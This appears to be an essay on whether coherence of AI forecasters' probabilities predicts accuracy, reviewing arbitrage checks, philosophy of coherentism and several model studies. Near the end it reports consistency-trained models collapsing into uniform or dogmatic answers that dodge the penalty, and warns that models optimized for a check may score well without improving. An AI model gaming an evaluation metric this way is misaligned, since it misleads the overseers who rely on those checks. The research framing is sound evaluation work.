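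No bettor can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, because it calculates every answer from one distribution. Its reasoning would be correct for drawing cards from a deck of twenty red and twenty black cards. It wrongly assumes that AI systems are like that deck, but that assumption doesn't violate any law of probability.

### Lawful but absurd

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, describes a less extreme case. An agent gives an 8 percent chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7 percent chance that it invades Austria. The pair is coherent because Austria is one of those countries and has the lower probability. But it implies that if Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, the chance that it invades Austria is 7/8, or 87.5 percent. FutureSearch suggests raising the first number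 a little and lowering the second a lot.

An evaluator can sometimes turn an absurdity like this into a contradiction by asking another question. Suppose the agent also gives a 4 percent chance that Russia invades Estonia but not Austria. A bettor can sell it tickets on that event and on the invasion of Austria for 11 cents in total, buy the general ticket from it for 8 cents, and keep at least 3 cents. But this works only if the agent doesn't believe what its first two answers imply. An agent that does expect Austria to be the target will give the new question at most 1 percent, which is consistent with those answers.

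The evaluator has to know something about Europe to see what is wrong with the original pair. Worsnip's *Coherence* distinguishes formal clashes between beliefs, which we can recognize from their pattern alone, from substantive clashes, which depend on what the beliefs are about. Believing that the cat has muddy paws and that it hasn't been outside is normally a substantive clash, but not if there is a tub of mud in the house. Dutch books detect only formal clashes. FutureSearch also has a language model look for substantive ones, and found that agents whose forecasts needed less repair were usually more accurate. But the reviewing model uses its own knowledge of the world, so this result is not evidence about probabilistic coherence alone.

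An agent that answered 50 percent to everything would be inconsistent, although it is a common example of consistency and FutureSearch calls it "perfectly consistent and useless". It would pass a negation check, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and a paraphrase check, because its answer never changes. But it would fail on three mutually exclusive outcomes, such as a win for the Democrats, for the Republicans or for anyone else. Its forecasts would add up to 1.5, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.167. On the fourteen events about D and R, the arbitrage profit would be 0.25.

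A forecaster can be coherent but uninformative by giving each of the four atoms 0.25. Coherence then requires it to answer 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, depending on how many atoms an event contains. These answers also depend on how the evaluator divides up the possibilities. If the evaluator splits "neither" into two atoms and the forecaster gives each of the five 0.20, its probability of deployment falls from 0.50 to 0.40, though it has learned nothing about deployment.

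### Dominance works in only one direction

For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better whatever happens. But a coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. Suppose one forecaster gives X a probability of 0.9 and not-X a probability of 0.2, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Only the second is coherent. If X is true, the incoherent forecaster's summed squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the coherent forecaster's is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62.

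If X is false, the incoherent forecaster scores 1.45 and the coherent one 0.02, so neither dominates the other. A coherent forecast beats 0.9 and 0.2 whether X is true or false only if it gives X a probability between about 0.842 and 0.851. The nearest coherent pair, 0.85 and 0.15, scores 0.045 if X is true and 1.445 if it is false.

That is a guaranteed improvement of 0.005. Knowing which way X will turn out helps far more, as the gap of 1.57 between the two forecasters shows. Dominance therefore gives a forecaster a reason to repair its own answers, but an evaluator can't use it to decide which of two forecasters to trust. If more coherent forecasters are more accurate in practice, the reason must be how they produce their answers.

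### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers have long debated whether beliefs that fit together are therefore likely to be true. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an old objection to this view, that for any coherent system of beliefs there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. Relying on de Finetti's theorem has the same problem, because two sets of forecasts can both be coherent and still contradict each other.

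Coherentists mean something stronger by coherence than obeying the laws of probability. C. I. Lewis (1946) counted a set of claims as coherent if each is more probable when we assume the others. In the running example, D and R meet this condition, because assuming deployment raises the probability of an incident from 0.40 to 0.533. If D and R were independent, with P(D and R) at 0.24, neither would support the other, but all fourteen probabilities could still be coherent in de Finetti's sense. Laurence BonJour's 1985 theory also requires, among other things, many inferential connections between beliefs and few unexplained anomalies. Calling this richer property mutual support avoids confusion.

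Lewis illustrated the value of coherence with unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other ninety-nine at random. After one accusation, the accused suspect is only 10 percent likely to be guilty. A second witness naming the same suspect raises that probability to 55 percent, and a third raises it to 93 percent. The probability rises this quickly because there are so many wrong names that witnesses who are guessing will rarely pick the same one.

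The effect is smaller when there are only two possibilities. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 80 percent of the time. After one witness affirms the claim, its probability is 0.80. Two independent witnesses would both affirm it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it were true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it were false, so if both affirm it, its probability rises to 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. If we instead ask the first witness again and get the same answer, the probability stays at 0.80.

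Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one said tells us nothing more about what the other will say. One witness's testimony can still help predict the other's. In the example, hearing the first affirm the claim raises the chance that the second will affirm it from 0.50 to 0.68, because it makes the claim itself more likely. Independence excludes any other link, such as copying or a shared rumour. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

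Dependence can also be partial. Suppose two witnesses are each still wrong 20 percent of the time, but both are wrong 16 percent of the time instead of the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Both are then right 76 percent of the time, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.76 / 0.92 = 0.83. The second witness adds 3 percentage points instead of 14.

BonJour accepted that witnesses must be independent but denied that any of them needs to be credible alone. With enough agreement, he argued, the truth of the story becomes the only available explanation. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) proves him wrong if "not credible" means that a single report leaves the probability of its claim unchanged. Such a witness is equally likely to affirm the claim whether it is true or false. For example, two witnesses who flip coins to decide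 what to say will both affirm the claim a quarter of the time, whether or not it is true, so their agreement does not change its probability, and adding more such witnesses would not help. If two independent witnesses are each right only 20 percent of the time, their agreement is evidence against the claim and lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.06.

BonJour might avoid this objection if, as William Roche reads him, he requires only that a single report leave the reported claim at 50 percent probability. But with a hundred suspects, a report that raised someone's probability of guilt from 1 percent to 50 percent would be very good evidence, so this reading makes BonJour's own claim much weaker.

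### More support can mean a less likely story

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that increasing the mutual support among a set of beliefs often makes the set less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a simple example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims support one another much better than the first two did, but three claims can never be more likely to all be true than any two of them.

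Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that we should ask how likely each individual belief is to be true. A person can avoid all false beliefs by believing almost nothing, but this is a poor way to acquire true ones. Learning that Tweety is a penguin may well make it more likely that Tweety is a bird and more likely that it cannot fly.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson found a deeper problem with the argument. Klein and Warfield had compared the probabilities of the claims without taking into account that somebody had reported them. When we do, the larger set can be the more probable one. Suppose that, before any reports, the possibilities for Tweety are as follows:

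| What Tweety is | Probability |
|---|---|
| A bird that flies | 0.48 |
| A flightless animal that isn't a bird | 0.48 |
| A flying animal that isn't a bird | 0.02 |
| A penguin | 0.01 |
| Another flightless bird | 0.01 |

Suppose also that each informant is independently right 80 percent of the time. Before the reports, the probability that Tweety is a bird that cannot fly is 2 percent, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 1 percent. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both are right is about 8 percent. After Rick's report, the probability that all three are right is about 14 percent. Rick's report also raises the probability that Tweety is a bird and the probability that it cannot fly from 54 to 58 percent each, so Merricks's point holds here too.

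So the 1994 argument fails, but later results against mutual support are harder to escape. They assume independent witnesses who are each somewhat credible, which are the conditions most favourable to the coherentist, and then ask whether more support always makes a story more likely. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that it doesn't, however we measure support. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims that are equally likely to be true at the outset:

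| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, after reports from good witnesses | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, after reports from poor witnesses | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The good witnesses are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and the poor ones twice as likely. To get the last two rows, we divide the probability of each case by ten, or by two, for every false claim in it, and then divide the "all true" probability by the new total. With good witnesses, two or three false claims are very unlikely, so the result depends mainly on the "exactly one false" row, where the second set does better. With poor witnesses, the 0.70 in the next row still has a large effect, and the second set falls behind.

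A measure of mutual support that depends only on the probabilities of the claims faces a counterexample whichever set it ranks higher, with good witnesses if it favors the first set and poor witnesses if it favors the second. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to assume that we can always rank two sets by how well their claims support each other.

Olsson published a different proof in 2005. In it, two witnesses of unknown reliability make the same claim, and their agreement is evidence about how reliable they are. He showed that if a measure of coherence varies at all with the probability of the claim in this situation, then there is some initial probability that the witnesses are reliable for which the "more coherent" case is less likely to be true.

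These theorems show only that mutual support does not always indicate truth, so it may still be a useful guide. Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, by almost every established measure, a set of statements that support each other more strongly is more likely to be true in most cases. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best available guide when we have no direct evidence. Michael Huemer rejects the theorems' definition of independence, though it is the standard one in probability theory. But even those who defend mutual support do not claim that a set of probabilities is likely to be accurate merely because it obeys the probability laws.

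### Does a coherent false story take coordination?

FutureSearch nevertheless argues that coherence is evidence of accuracy. Forecasts that are consistent but wrong have to describe a coherent world that isn't ours. Each must look defensible by itself, and all must be wrong together "in a coordinated direction". FutureSearch thinks this is hard, and concludes that an agent's forecasts are probably good if they are individually reasonable and also fit together.

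This is Lewis's argument with forecasts in place of witnesses, and it too requires them to be individually credible and independent. FutureSearch meets the first condition by assuming that each forecast is reasonable. Independence is more doubtful. If a forecaster made a separate mistake on each of the fourteen questions about D and R, its answers would almost certainly contradict each other. But if it calculated all its answers from one table, a single mistaken idea behind the table could make most of them wrong without making them inconsistent.

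Suppose the forecaster overestimates the quality of the developer's safety testing. It still gives deployment (D) a probability of 0.60, but it lowers P(R given D) from 0.533 to 0.20 and P(R given not D) from 0.20 to 0.05. P(R) then falls from 0.40 to 0.14, and P(D and R) falls from 0.32 to 0.12. Of the fourteen answers, only those for D and not-D stay the same. The new answers are still coherent with each other, and none looks ridiculous. A forecaster could make these coordinated errors on purpose, but an honest misunderstanding has the same effect.

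Even different language models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures as possible causes. But these correlations exaggerate how much the models share mistakes, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters that answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

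*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers cleaner evidence because it examines which wrong answers models choose. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. This weakens the central step of Lewis's argument, which assumes that false witnesses have many stories to choose from and no reason to choose the same one.

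Answers from a single model come from the same weights and training data, so they are probably less independent than answers from two models. FutureSearch's argument still partly holds, because a coherent set of answers is unlikely to contain many unrelated mistakes. The argument is much weaker when a false assumption affects all the answers at once, and asking the same model more questions may only produce more answers based on that assumption. A second model with different sources of information would provide a better check, but suitable models may be getting harder to find. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy alone would produce.

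## How coherence and accuracy go together in tested models

Fluri and colleagues began this kind of testing in 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Both models often contradicted themselves, but GPT-4, the more capable model, did so less on all four checks. One check used the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 0.2 on 53 percent of question pairs, compared with 11 percent for GPT-4.

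Nobody graded those forecasts, so we can't tell whether the more coherent model was also more accurate. Later studies each compared seven to fifteen forecasters, and in all of them the more coherent forecasters were usually more accurate. The reason is less clear, and it matters to an evaluator deciding whether to trust a particular model.

### More coherent models usually forecast better

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, some of them with and without an instruction to reason before answering. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. The events all came after the models' training data ended, but the answers were known by September 2024, so the researchers could grade the forecasts. They had GPT-4o combine the questions into small groups linked by a law of probability, such as D, R and "D and R".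 Each model then answered every question without seeing its other answers.

The researchers measured how closely incoherence tracked the Brier score across 14 combinations of model and prompt on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. Lower is better for both measures, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. These are some of the results for the logarithmic measure of incoherence:

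| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(D) times P(R given D) equals P(D and R) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(D and R) is possible given P(D) and P(R) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(R) and P(not R) add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A paraphrase gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(D or R) is possible given P(D) and P(R) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Scores on the conditional probability check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. This makes sense because that check, unlike the negation check, catches a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were, if anything, less accurate. The correlation was −0.36, but with only 12 forecasters this could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval about −0.77 to 0.27).

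Luck has probably also inflated the 0.92, because it is the highest of forty correlations in the study (ten checks, two measures of incoherence and two sets of questions). Several of the forecasters were the same model with different prompts, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 separate models would.

Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency checks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models' error rates on MMLU's college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten consistency checks together had only slightly higher correlations, 0.62 and 0.49, even though MMLU doesn't test forecasting. The study's other measure, which counts standard deviations, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. So the checks may measure something about forecasting that a general exam doesn't,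 but a large part of the correlation could simply reflect that some models are better at most things.

Andrews and Sarkar tested more models on a narrower subject. They drew 100 "stock-days", each one stock on one date between August and December 2025. For each one, they showed 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked their 14 questions, each in a separate session, about which of four ranges the next day's return would fall in.

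The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings of the models were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Arbitrage profit separated the models more clearly. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs when measured by profit, but for only 32 when measured by Brier score.

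Arbitrage profit isn't a better measure of forecasting skill just because it separates more pairs of models, since answer length could also separate them very precisely. The Brier scores are close together mainly because nobody can predict a stock's next daily return very well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that ignored the stock's history and gave every range its bell-curve probability would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The accuracy test therefore mostly measured whether the models gave sensible base rates. It's a poor guide to how they would rank on questions about wars or elections, where knowledge helps much more.

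Some of the correlation is also arithmetic, because replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones always improves the Brier score. For Mistral Small 3.2, the improvement would be at least 0.0028, about 15 percent of the gap between the best and worst models. Memory of the actual returns might explain some of the rest, because it would help on both measures and the training data of several models may include the test period.

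FutureSearch found a similar pattern on more realistic questions. It compared nine research agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The agents read dozens of pages from a frozen copy of the web for each question before giving a probability. A reviewing model then adjusted each agent's forecasts to make them fit together, and FutureSearch used the size of the adjustments to measure inconsistency. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the smallest adjustments, at 0.96 percentage points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the largest, at 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between inconsistency and forecast error was 0.85. Inconsistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score, which measures forecast error directly, separated 22.

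However, the reviewer also uses its own knowledge of the world, so this doesn't test coherence alone. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, it will move bad forecasts further than good ones, even if they don't conflict with anything. The correlation may therefore partly mean that agents are more accurate when they agree with the reviewer.

The reviewer's changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The agents that needed larger changes usually gained more. We would expect this if consistency helps, but also if the reviewer has knowledge that the weaker agents lack. We could distinguish these explanations by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones, then comparing the gains. FutureSearch sells forecasts, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the test.

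### Do strong models still fail simple checks?

FutureSearch reports that frontier agents rarely fail simple logical checks, so it looks for subtler problems. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks. The first was whether a model gave consistent probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes. The second was whether it rated a stricter outcome, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000, no more likely than a looser one, such as a price above $200,000. If nearly every strong model passes such checks, the checks can't help an evaluator choose between those models.

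But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found large inconsistencies in a system that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench and used another model to write related ones, including the opposite of each. GPT-5.1's probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square).

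These contradictions went along with a loss of accuracy. GPT-5.1 was worse at forecasting the same events when the question asked whether they would fail to happen, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both, because if it gives an event a probability of 0.40 it must give the opposite 0.60, and its error is the same size either way.

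These results may differ because the researchers asked the questions differently. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the outcomes were alternatives within a single forecasting event, while Yuan and colleagues put each question to GPT-5.1 separately. Experiments on prompts suggest that such differences matter a lot.

### The same model can look coherent or incoherent

Andrews and Sarkar varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their 15 models. When they asked all 14 questions about a stock at once, the model's incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as large as rounding would produce. The model is evidently worse at giving probabilities that fit together when it has to answer one question without seeing the others.

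Asking related questions together doesn't always make a model's answers more coherent. Pairing an event with its opposite made them more coherent, but pairing events with a weaker logical connection made them less so. Extra information also had mixed effects. Incoherence fell when the researchers told the model how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose sharply when they instead told it to count these frequencies itself and then apply its judgment. Naming the company also increased incoherence, and adding a news headline about it increased it further.

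Most of the irrelevant remarks added to the questions increased incoherence, in some cases by about a factor of ten. In some versions, the person asking mentioned having had coffee, having a phone battery at 70 percent, or feeling optimistic. In another, they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent.

A remark like the last one could do this by pulling the answers to a question and its negation in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster believes R has probability 0.40, and a mention of 70 percent pulls each of its answers a tenth of the way towards 0.70. It then gives R a probability of 0.43 and not-R a probability of 0.61. These add up to 1.04, so the arbitrage profit is 0.02.

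Incoherence also depends on which questions the evaluator asks. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks moving together, the arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the total profit in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, since the bettor can still make all the old bets. So the researchers also compared sets with equal numbers of questions, and the sets with closer logical links still produced more incoherence, by 0.001 for questions about two stocks and 0.002 for questions about two days.

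For returns on a day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the average for next-day returns. This might mean the model is less coherent about the distant future. But the long-range questions also had longer, more complicated instructions, which alone could have caused the increase.

Treating a coherence score as a fixed property of a model is therefore risky. A prompt can change one model's score tenfold, which is large even compared with the hundredfold range across the 15 models. An evaluator comparing models has to give them all the same prompt, but a different prompt might still produce a different ranking. Andrews and Sarkar point out that they have not tested whether theirs would change. The evaluator should also test the model in the way people will use it, because a good score on 14 questions asked together gives little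 assurance to users who will each ask one question.

Prompting a model to be more consistent in one way can make it less consistent in others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations fell from 11 to 3 percent of cases on the negation check, but rose from 12.5 to 17 percent on paraphrases and from 59 to 69 percent on Bayes' rule, which connects P(A given B) with P(B given A). The increases may be partly noise, since those checks used only 104 and 51 sets of questions, but they are no evidence that improving one kind of consistency improves the others.

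### Random and persistent contradictions

A model may contradict itself because its answers vary at random or because its underlying estimates conflict. Averaging several answers to the same question reduces only the random variation. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts for 95 percent of questions, so averaging made it only slightly more coherent. GPT-5.1 with web search varied much more, and averaging ten of its attempts reduced the squared error on Yuan and colleagues' negation check by 76 percent.

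*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured the two kinds separately in seven recent models. The test uses the same rule that gave P(R) = 0.40 in our example by averaging the probability of an incident with and without deployment. In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how reliable each source has been. It is asked for the probability that the plant closes (correct answer 0.307), that a certain newspaper is careful (0.258), that the plant closes if the newspaper is careful (0.114), and that it closes if the newspaper is careless (0.374). The correct answers fit together because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash then compared each model's direct answer for the plant with the answer implied by its other three.

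Potash used three wordings of some items to test which contradictions survived rewording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the direct and implied answers, equivalent to about 6 or 7 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. But GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording and may have no persistent part. Gemini's gaps varied just as much, but around nonzero values. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gaps considerably but leave much of Gemini's.

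Longer reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 400 and 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones wrote between 4,400 and 7,200. When the same model reasoned for longer on one wording of a question than on another, its answers were no more coherent.

### Coherence and accuracy within one model

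Potash's items have exact correct answers, so we can compare coherence with accuracy without waiting for events. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between average incoherence and average error is about 0.85, similar to that in the studies of real forecasts.

The pattern also holds from item to item. In every model, items with larger contradictions tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error on clearly incoherent items was 2.2 to 4.8 times that on coherent ones. Differences in ability between models can't explain this, because each comparison involves only one model.

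Arithmetic again explains part of the link between coherence and accuracy. If the direct answer and the implied answer are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. Hard items can also make a model both inaccurate and inconsistent. Evaluators can still use contradictions as a warning, and those who can't check every forecast should start with the ones that conflict.

An evaluator who finds a contradiction still can't tell from it which answer to trust. On clearly incoherent items, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. The evaluator would have to use questions with known answers to learn which answer is usually closer for each model.

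Yuan and colleagues' test may be the most informative, because they varied the coherence of a single forecaster in several ways. The table shows how some of their methods changed GPT-5.1's Brier score and two kinds of violation, compared with its original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Probabilities in the wrong order |
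|---|---|---|---|
| Average ten attempts at each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Show GPT-5.1 its forecasts and reasoning on related questions | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent ones | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Push every forecast further from 50 percent | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Show GPT-5.1 its forecasts and the rules, and ask for consistent ones | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

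Two of the methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts more accurate and the other less accurate. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts guarantees an improvement across a whole group of related questions, but Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score only on the original question in each group. Showing GPT-5.1 its earlier reasoning improved accuracy substantially but left most of the contradictions in place. An evaluator who chose between these methods by coherence alone could have picked the worst one for accuracy.

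The two most accurate methods both did more than require consistency. Averaging reduces random errors, and reasoning about a related question can include evidence that the forecaster overlooked the first time. In the last method, GPT-5.1 was given only the questions, the forecasts and the rules. It could use these to make the forecasts consistent, but apparently couldn't identify which ones to change.

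### What the correlation supports

The comparisons between models are good evidence that a model's coherence gives some indication of its accuracy when we know nothing else about it. An evaluator choosing between two unfamiliar models of the kinds tested so far would be sensible to prefer the more coherent one, especially if the gap were large and the test included conditional questions.

Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single model. If an evaluator predicts a new model's Brier score from its coherence, using a correlation of 0.85, the typical error would be about 53 percent of the error from ignoring coherence and guessing the average score. With the correlation of 0.49 that Paleka and colleagues found on news questions, it would be 87 percent. Both figures assume that the new model resembles the ones in the study.

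Coherence and accuracy probably correlate because general ability improves both. Larger and better-trained models know more about the world and make fewer mistakes in reasoning. Learning to forecast may also make a model more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which training on the outcomes of forecasts reduced contradictions that the training didn't target. None of this implies that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate.

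This also limits what a developer can learn from coherence when comparing two versions of the same model. FutureSearch would like to use its measure to decide whether last week's change to an agent helped. But if the correlation comes mostly from differences in general ability, it may be much weaker between two about equally capable versions. Yuan and colleagues' results are closer to this situation, and the most coherent forecasts in them included both better and worse ones.

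The forecasters in these studies are also few and similar to each other. Nearly all are language models from a handful of companies. Paleka and colleagues left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25 to avoid making the correlation look too good, so their results don't cover very bad forecasters. They also mention an earlier experiment that used a different kind of question, testing whether models repeat common misconceptions. It found little or no correlation between accuracy and giving the same answer to paraphrases.

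Chess programs give some idea of what could happen in other kinds of systems. Fluri and colleagues tested two engines that play far better than any human. One of them, Leela, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances drastically when the researchers rotated or mirrored a position in a way that makes no difference to the game. Leela became more consistent when it searched more moves before each decision, so ability and consistency went together within one design, but stronger designs weren't necessarily more consistent.

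No one has shown that the correlation also holds for distant events, where evaluators need it most. These studies graded forecasts about the next day or the next few months. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 groups of questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers should eventually be able to check whether the models that were more coherent in 2024 also predicted events four years ahead more accurately.

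The correlation is least reliable for a model that someone has optimized to pass the check. Similarly, an employer may reasonably use spelling to choose between applicants if those who spell well also do better work, but good spelling becomes much weaker evidence once applicants know this and start using a spellchecker. The models in these comparisons seem to have become coherent mostly as a by-product of getting better at other things. When Paleka and colleagues instead adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

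## What happens when models are trained to be coherent

More coherent models tend to be more accurate, so researchers have tried to make models more accurate by making them more coherent. They have done this both by correcting models' answers and by changing their training. Coherence usually improved, at least on the checks they targeted. Accuracy improved only when something else, such as a set of known answers or knowledge the model already had, helped determine which coherent answers the model gave.

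### Correcting forecasts one at a time

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster around the small model GPT-4o-mini. It answers a question in four steps:

1. Write one or more logically related questions, such as the question's negation or a paraphrase.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a probability for each question separately.
3. Find the prices to which a trader would move these probabilities to guarantee the largest profit. The new prices are consistent with each other.
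4. Return the new price for the original question and discard the rest.

In the earlier example of 0.5 for X and 0.6 for not-X, ArbitrageForecaster would give X a probability of about 0.449.

ArbitrageForecaster can still give inconsistent answers, because it writes new related questions each time it answers one. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster answers the original question by combining the first two forecasts, which gives about 0.55. It answers the paraphrase by combining the second and third, which gives about 0.65, so its two answers are as far apart as before. Negation causes less inconsistency because the negation of not-X is usually X, and both answers then come from the same pair of forecasts.

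Paleka and colleagues also applied the procedure to its own output, up to four times. Violations of the targeted check kept falling, most for negation and least for the rule that conditional forecasts must average out to the unconditional one. Targeting negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But accuracy did not reliably improve, and neither did consistency on untargeted checks.

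The guaranteed improvement applies to a whole group of forecasts, as in Yuan and colleagues' test, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. If X turns out to be true, moving the forecast for X from 0.5 to 0.449 raises its squared error from 0.25 to 0.30. The compensating improvement is in the forecast for not-X, which the user didn't request.

The experiment used one small model and a few settings, so it can't show that such corrections never help. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well without forecasting better, and they suggest having an adversary look for questions on which the model contradicts itself.

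### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy tried something similar on small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The single-author study used simple statements, such as comparisons of mountain heights, instead of forecasts, but Dragonevskiy trained the models directly on arbitrage profit and measured how their accuracy changed.

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured how incoherent four models already were, and planned to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for all of them. All four medians were below that threshold. The median was 0.024 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, almost exactly zero for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and 0.019 for SmolLM3. Dragonevskiy accepted this result on the original measure but went on to examine where incoherence remained.

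The 7-billion-parameter model was almost completely certain of nearly everything. On a scale where a 50 percent answer scores 0 and a certain answer scores 1, it scored close to 1 on almost every type of question. Even the tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, and a score of 0.70 means a probability of about 95 or 5 percent. Many of the statements were about made-up objects, so the model had no grounds for such confidence.

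Extreme confidence makes many checks easy to pass. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything gives a statement and its paraphrase the same probability. It also agrees that A is higher than B, that B is higher than C, and that A is higher than C. It fails negation checks because it says "yes" to both X and not-X, but a median over many types of check can hide this failure.

Asking for the probability of the same statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English, also exposed contradictions. If we treat the two probabilities as betting prices, a bettor could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, for an average guaranteed profit of 0.064 per unit staked against the 7-billion-parameter model. Because the bettor splits the stake between two tickets, that profit corresponds to an average gap of about 13 percentage points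 between the two answers. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but contradicted itself badly about mountain heights and river lengths, which it probably knew less well. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly, as it was much more confident about real things than about made-up ones.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest Qwen model. In all eight runs, the model learned the correct answers to some factual questions. Four runs also added a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor, who could bet on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two formats. On statements outside the training set, the median profit from bets on a statement and its negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003 with the penalty. Without the penalty, it rose to 0.331, so learning facts alone had made the model less coherent.

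However, two of the four penalized runs collapsed. Their accuracy on questions that required combining two comparisons fell to the level of guessing, while the runs without the penalty averaged 95 percent. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse:

- The model gave every statement a probability of 50 percent.
- The model gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

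Both avoid the penalty completely. Similarly, a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes negation and paraphrase checks, and a dogmatic but consistent one passes every check.

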